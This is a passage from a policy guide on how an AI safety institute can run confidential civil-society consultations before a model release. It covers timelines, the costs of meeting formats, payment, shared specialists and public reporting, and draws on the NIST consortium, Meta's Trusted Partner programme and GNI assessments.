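These durations are assumptions, so a convener should ask the developer for its figures before inviting anyone. No group could advise by day 6, when most would still be discussing the NDA with their boards. If only retraining would fix a problem, the institute has to start earlier or persuade the developer to move the release. In theory, advice to postpone the release can arrive later than any other advice, but by day 27 the developer may have promised the model to customers, so a group that wants a delay should ask for it much sooner.

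The institute mainly wants advice on missed harms and safeguards. It therefore sets the deadline at day 20 and works backwards.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The institute invites the groups and sends the agreement, the funding form and questions they can discuss with their members |
| 1–7 | The groups settle the terms and sign, and the institute replaces any that decline |
| 8 | Readers receive background material that is not sensitive |
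| 10–12 | Readers study the results and the method in three sittings of eight people |
| 13–16 | Readers ask for missing material, return to the reading room if they need to, and send a page of first comments |
| 17 | The institute describes the likely effects of the unfixed weakness |
| 18 | The groups meet |
| 20 | Final comments go, unedited, to the person who decides on the release |
| 23 | That person decides, and the institute tells the groups the outcome |
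| 30 | The developer releases the model |
| 45 | The institute sends each group a written reply to its recommendations |
| 50–57 | The groups check the draft report |
| 60 | The institute publishes the report |

This schedule is tight even though the institute built its pool and drafted its agreement before the model arrived. METR's specialists took 19 days to send Anthropic a list of disagreements after receiving its unpublished supplement. The 24 readers have about ten days, so their question has to be narrower. The schedule leaves a gap between days 13 and 16 because first readings can be wrong, as reviewers from METR and Redwood found on their third visit to OpenAI.

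If the developer brings the release forward by five days, the last useful day for advice on safeguards becomes day 15, before the groups have met. The institute should ask the developer at the start to give notice of any change to the release date. If the date moves, the institute should drop the questions on which the groups' advice can no longer make a difference and tell the groups why.

### Joint meetings, separate meetings and written comment

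The groups could comment in one joint meeting, in 12 separate meetings or only in writing. To compare the time these options take, suppose that a joint meeting lasts three hours, a separate meeting lasts one hour, and four of the institute's staff attend each meeting. Suppose also that without a meeting, each group spends three extra hours on a fuller written comment, which takes the staff an hour to read.

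| | Joint meeting | Separate meetings | Writing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff hours | 12 | 48 | 12 |
| Hours for all 12 groups | 72 | 24 | 36 |
| Total | 84 | 72 | 48 |
| Speaking time for each group | 15 minutes at most | Up to an hour | None |

The joint meeting takes the most time overall, but it seems quick to the convener because it would use only 12 hours of staff time. With 24 groups, each would have at most seven and a half minutes to speak, so their 24 readers would spend most of the meeting listening to one another.

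Some of that listening is useful. A domestic-abuse charity might want the model to refuse every question about locating a phone, while an organisation of blind people might object that its members need help finding lost phones. If the two groups met together, they could work out a safeguard that both accept. Otherwise, the institute would hear two incompatible requests and have to settle the matter itself, perhaps without telling either group about the other.

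Separate meetings suit groups that would not speak frankly in front of the others, or that have information about individual victims. But the convener can give groups slightly different accounts of the facts without anyone noticing. Written comments leave an exact record and let part-time workers answer when convenient, but the staff cannot clarify ambiguous sentences in time.

The EU code's drafters combined written submissions with meetings, and the institute can do the same on a smaller scale. Each group sends its page of first comments before it hears the others, so the most confident speaker does not set everyone's opinion. The joint meeting covers only the points where the comments differ, and any group can also ask for a private half-hour meeting. The developer's staff can answer factual questions in the first hour and then leave.

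The chair should come from outside the institute. The US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, attended a meeting run this way in September 2024. The Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) records that one of that academic institute's laboratories hosted the session and two of its scholars moderated it while government staff listened.

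### An hours budget

The budget below is based on one joint meeting and a file like the one in the invented example. Some of the convener's work does not depend on how many groups take part.

| Convener's task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Redacting the file and writing the summary | 60 in total |
| Running the reading room and the meeting | 36 in total |
| Writing the public report | 40 in total |
| Settling the agreement | 3 for each group |
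| Replying to recommendations | 2 for each group |

With *n* groups, the convener spends 136 + 5*n* hours. Each group spends 20 hours: two on the agreement and funding form, three asking members the non-secret questions, four reading, six in the meeting, three writing and two checking the report. The reading and meeting hours are totals for the two people who attend from each group. These figures exclude travel.

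| | 12 groups | 24 groups | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convener | 196 hours | 256 hours | 60 hours |
| All the groups together | 240 hours | 480 hours | 240 hours |
| Total | 436 hours | 736 hours | 300 hours |

The groups therefore put in four-fifths of the extra hours needed to add participants. A convener can double the number of groups it claims to have consulted by spending 31% more of its own time, which reduces its time per group from about 16 hours to 11. Each group still spends 20 hours but gets half as long to speak.

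The budget slightly understates the convener's share. A reading room with eight places would need six two-hour sittings, instead of three, for 48 readers. If two staff supervise each sitting, the three additional sittings add 12 staff hours. The groups would still bear 77% of the extra cost.

Replying to 12 groups takes 24 hours, or 12% of the convener's time. The replies come after the release, when the staff may already be working on another model, so a busy convener will be tempted to skip them. Skipping them would save one person three days of work, but the groups would be unable to tell whether their 240 hours of work had any effect.

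A little extra work by the convener can also save the groups more time than it takes. If four extra hours of editing the summary for clarity saved each of the 24 readers half an hour, the groups would save 12 hours in total. A standard agreement that several groups have already negotiated would save time for both the convener and the groups.

Twenty hours is also a bigger burden for a small group. A large union can give the work to its research department, but in a small organisation the only person who follows AI loses half a week. Ten such invitations a year would take five weeks of that person's time. Conveners should therefore tell one another when they plan to consult, and avoid sending the same small group two files in the same month.

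### What happened in the US consortium

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital-rights non-profit, joined a consortium of outside organisations that NIST, the US standards agency, set up to support the AI Safety Institute. In 2024, CDT warned in *Ensuring NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium Lives Up to its Potential* that public-interest members with fewer resources risked "being crowded out" by organisations that could afford to have several people follow and shape the agenda. CDT feared that motivated interests could then capture the process without anyone intending it. It wanted NIST to make a particular effort to include the smaller members and to explain how it would make decisions.

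CDT made this prediction as the consortium's work was getting under way, and later events do not settle whether it was right. The consortium began with more than 280 organisations. On 29 May 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name, refocused it on AI measurement, innovation and adoption, and invited more "technically capable organizations" to join. NIST selects from complete applications on a first-come, first-served basis, which favours organisations with staff free to apply quickly. Existing members had to sign an amendment to stay. NIST's announcement does not break the membership down by type, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the smaller public-interest groups remained.

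The new terms would also make it hard for a member that felt crowded out to complain in public. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* limit what members can say publicly about the consortium to one fixed statement, which describes the member as collaborating with NIST to promote "innovative and secure development and use of AI". A member that plans to publish an opinion article has to send NIST the draft for clearance.

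The paperwork is also hardest on small members. Each organisation's agreement must name everyone who contributes, even informally, and a new person cannot take part until NIST has amended it. If a charity's only AI specialist left, the charity could not contribute until NIST had added a replacement. A convener can avoid this by letting each group name a substitute at the start. The consortium develops ways to measure AI rather than reviewing one developer's unpublished results, so its terms are more a warning about administration than a direct precedent.

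### What Meta's Trusted Partners reported

Much fuller evidence of the burden comes from Meta's Trusted Partner programme, in which outside organisations report dangerous posts on Facebook and Instagram and comment on the company's policies. In February 2023 it had 465 member organisations covering 122 countries, and Meta did not pay them for taking part. Internews' *Safety at Stake* (2023) reviews the programme using interviews, surveys and informal discussions with 24 members. Internews, a non-profit that supports independent media, was also a member.

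Almost every partner interviewed had sent reports that received only an automatic receipt. Internews waited 232 days for an answer to one of its reports, about incitement to violence against LGBT people. Two partners had stopped reporting because replies came so late or not at all. Partners who knew someone at Meta got better results by messaging that person directly, which made the official channel least useful to groups without contacts.

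Many partners had also advised Meta on its policies. They thought Meta consulted more actively than other platforms, but said that without follow-up the consultations often seemed performative. One partner had given Meta a list of what its staff needed from a safer reporting tool. Meta didn't come back until it had a working prototype, and five years later the partner barely used the tool. In its comments on a draft of the review, Meta cited this tool as an example of successful consultation.

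Internews could approach only partners it already knew of, because Meta keeps the membership list private and declined to tell partners about the review. Unhappy partners may have been more willing to take part. Computing's *Meta Trusted Partner Program failing to fulfil core remit* reported Meta's reply that the reporting problems of such a small sample did not give "a full or accurate picture of the program".

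Meta later published its own figures in *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel* (2025). The share of cases resolved within five days rose from 69% in the second quarter of 2022 to 81% two years later, and the median time to a reply fell from 1.02 days to 0.87. In that same quarter of 2022, Internews sent the report that waited 232 days. Both accounts can be true, because the median does not show how long the slowest cases take, and 19% of cases still took more than five days in 2024. The figures cover reports about posts, so they do not show whether Meta answered advice on its policies.

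A convener can set a maximum reply time as well as an average, and publish its slowest reply time. It should also give every group the same named contact and log each group's questions, so that a small charity does not wait longer than a better-connected organisation.

### Paying groups without buying their support

Some of the partners Internews interviewed wanted Meta to compensate them, while others thought its funding would compromise their integrity and make criticism harder. Meta said it had given donations to roughly half its partners in Latin America, Asia, Africa and the Middle East, but described these as support for the organisations, not payment for a service. None of the partners interviewed had received a donation.

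Groups that are not paid for a consultation have to fund the work some other way. Internews noted that the partners who reported most often did so through projects funded by bodies such as the European Commission and the US State Department, so public aid money was subsidising safety work for Meta. A small charity without such a grant has to use donations, or decline if it cannot afford to. Unpaid consultations therefore tend to select groups that already have money, including money from developers.

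Payment is unlikely to sway a group much if it is modest and the same for everyone. At an assumed £50 an hour, 20 hours come to £1,000 for each group and £12,000 for all 12. The invented consumer body has an annual income of £1 million, so £1,000 is 0.1% of it. The larger danger is that a group might soften its comments in the hope of another contract, so the convener should publish the rate and pay each group before its comments are due, with no conditions on what it advises.

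The institute should pay each group a fee from its own budget. If the developer has to provide the money, it can pay the total to the institute, which distributes it without telling the developer which groups accepted. Any group should be able to refuse the fee and still claim for travel, interpreters and childcare.

As a further safeguard, a consulted group could agree not to seek new money from the developer for a year. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), whose members include technology companies, rights groups, academics and investors, has a similar rule for the paid assessors who confidentially review how those companies handle government demands that affect free expression and privacy. According to GNI's *Assessment FAQ*, assessors may not take a job with a company they review for 12 months, or do related advisory work for it. Most consulted groups would lose nothing by agreeing to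 the one-year limit, and it would address the suspicion that they were taking part in the hope of a grant.

### Sharing technical staff

The convener can also provide a specialist to explain the test method to the groups. Suppose each of the 12 groups would need five hours to understand it without help, or 60 hours in total. A specialist who spent ten hours preparing an explanation and answering questions might save most of that time. The groups should choose the specialist, since one from the developer or the institute would tend to defend the tests.

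But shared advice can make the groups' views less independent. Suppose the specialist has a 70% chance of spotting a particular flaw in the tests, and each of the 12 groups has a 10% chance of spotting it alone. If the groups look independently, at least one of them finds the flaw 72% of the time (1 − 0.9^12). If the specialist also looks independently, someone finds it 92% of the time. If the groups adopt the specialist's view instead of looking, the chance is only 70%, and the institute receives 12 letters that seem to confirm one another. These percentages are invented, but the chance of finding a flaw falls whenever groups stop looking for themselves.

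The specialist should therefore explain how the tests work and leave the groups to judge them. The specialist's own opinion can go to everyone after the first comments are in, and the groups should write their own final comments.

Outside critics of AI companies have different priorities, which conveners could miss if they asked for one joint letter instead. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four open letters on AI oversight published between July and October 2026. The letters had few signatories in common and different priorities, although all four treated independent oversight as essential. Pielemeier, who directs GNI, regards this as a damaging lack of coordination. But the different priorities also help a convener looking for missed harms, because the groups look in different places.

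### A public record that reveals no secrets

The report on day 60 should let an outsider judge the consultation without learning anything from the confidential file. It needs six things:

- who took part, including how many groups the institute invited, how many signed and how many finished
- the exact question, the decision it was meant to inform and the date of that decision
- the terms, with a blank copy of the agreement, the fee and the groups' funding declarations
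- what the groups advised
- where they disagreed, with numbers
- what the institute and the developer each did in response, and why

The 2024 listening session is a good model for the first and fourth items. The readout lists the 15 organisations present, including the host, and groups their advice by subject. The organisations wanted the US institute to clarify its mission, cover harms from current uses of AI as well as security risks, and draw on social scientists. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what someone said but not reveal who said it.

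The readout is much weaker on disagreement and response. It attributes some points to "participants" and others to "some participants", so a reader cannot tell whether two people or 12 held a view, or whether anyone objected. It contains no reply from the government, although participants had asked for feedback showing how developers used test results. The session also concerned research plans, so writing the readout did not require keeping anything secret.

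Non-company members of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) nominate cases for review, as its *Adapting GNI's Assessment Process to Meet Evolving Expectations* explains. Accredited assessors then study these cases, read internal documents and interview staff. The company can correct factual errors and suggest redactions before the assessors' report goes to a committee and then to GNI's board. The board, which includes companies, civil society, academics and investors, decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to follow GNI's principles and improving over time. It can demand corrections, place a company under special review or end its membership.

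The Global Network Initiative (GNI) publishes a report that combines the cases and makes most of them anonymous. *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023) gives the number of companies (11), interviews (114) and cases (88), along with the board's verdict on each company. Figures like these show how much evidence is behind a verdict without disclosing anything sensitive. Each company must also tell the public about its own result within six months.

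The board of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) found that all 11 companies were making good-faith efforts. The finding may be correct, but readers who cannot see the evidence cannot tell whether the companies did well or the test was lenient, and companies hold some of the board's seats. Companies can also limit what assessors see. GNI's *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014) acknowledged that claims of lawyer-client privilege had restricted the assessors' access to information. GNI is also slow. It published the 2021/2022 results in October 2023, whereas an AI model may have a successor within months.

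The institute can publish the kinds of figures GNI does and a list of names like the listening session's, along with the votes and responses readers need to judge the outcome. Part of the invented report might look like this.

| Advice | Support | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Test disguised requests from abusive partners | Seven groups for, none against | The institute added such requests before release |
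| Postpone the release | Nine for, three against | The developer refused and said it would rely on monitoring |
| Refuse all questions about locating phones | Two for, three against | The developer chose a warning message instead |

The table doesn't reveal any attacks, test questions or scores. It also separates the institute's decisions from the developer's, so neither can blame the other for a rejected recommendation. It credits the groups too, which matters because developers seldom say publicly that an outsider's finding led to a change.

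Publishing a group's advice can reveal a confidential finding. An attacker who read "warn Welsh speakers" would know which language to try, so the public report might say "warn the users most at risk" and give the date on which the institute will publish the full wording. Anonymity is also harder to keep when few groups take part. If only one trade union took part, a comment about workplace monitoring would effectively identify it. The institute should ask each group beforehand whether it wants its name beside its advice, and let it change its mind after reading the draft.

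Agreed minutes prevent later arguments about what the groups said. A Trusted Partner told Internews that both sides should be able to edit the notes of a consultation and should each keep a copy, so that partners could prove it if the company misdescribed their advice. For confidential sessions, the institute can store the full minutes securely and give each group a redacted copy to keep.

### Signs that a consultation is failing

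Late material is the earliest sign that a consultation is going wrong. If the groups receive the summary on day 18 instead of day 10, they have two days to read it, meet and write. The institute should then move the deadline, and the release if necessary, or narrow the question. If it can do neither, its report should state how many days the groups had. A single delay may be due to trouble with redactions, but a convener that is late every time probably does not need the advice.

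Silence after the comments go in is harder to interpret, because the staff may be working on them. The groups should therefore have a written deadline for the reply, which is day 45 in the invented timetable. If that day passes without a reply, they can ask the person who settles disputes to find out whether the decision-maker received their comments. A reply that thanks a group for its "valuable input" but mentions none of its recommendations counts as no reply.

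The convener should look at which groups leave. In the invented example, nine of the 12 groups oppose the release. If six of those nine left before the final comments, three of the remaining six would oppose it, and the institute could truthfully report that the groups were evenly divided. Publishing how many groups signed and how many finished would show that half had left. People who have lost faith in a process seldom fill in its feedback form, so the institute should also ask every group that leaves for its reasons and offer to publish them.

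The clearest sign is that someone cites the consultation as an endorsement. Meta did something close to this when it presented exercises as models of good consultation, although participants told Internews that the company had ignored their concerns. The institute can guard against this by requiring, in its agreements with the groups and the developer, that anyone who mentions the consultation also give the number of groups for and against release. If the developer's launch announcement says only that it "worked with 12 civil-society groups", the institute should publish the nine-to-three split the same day, without waiting for day 60.
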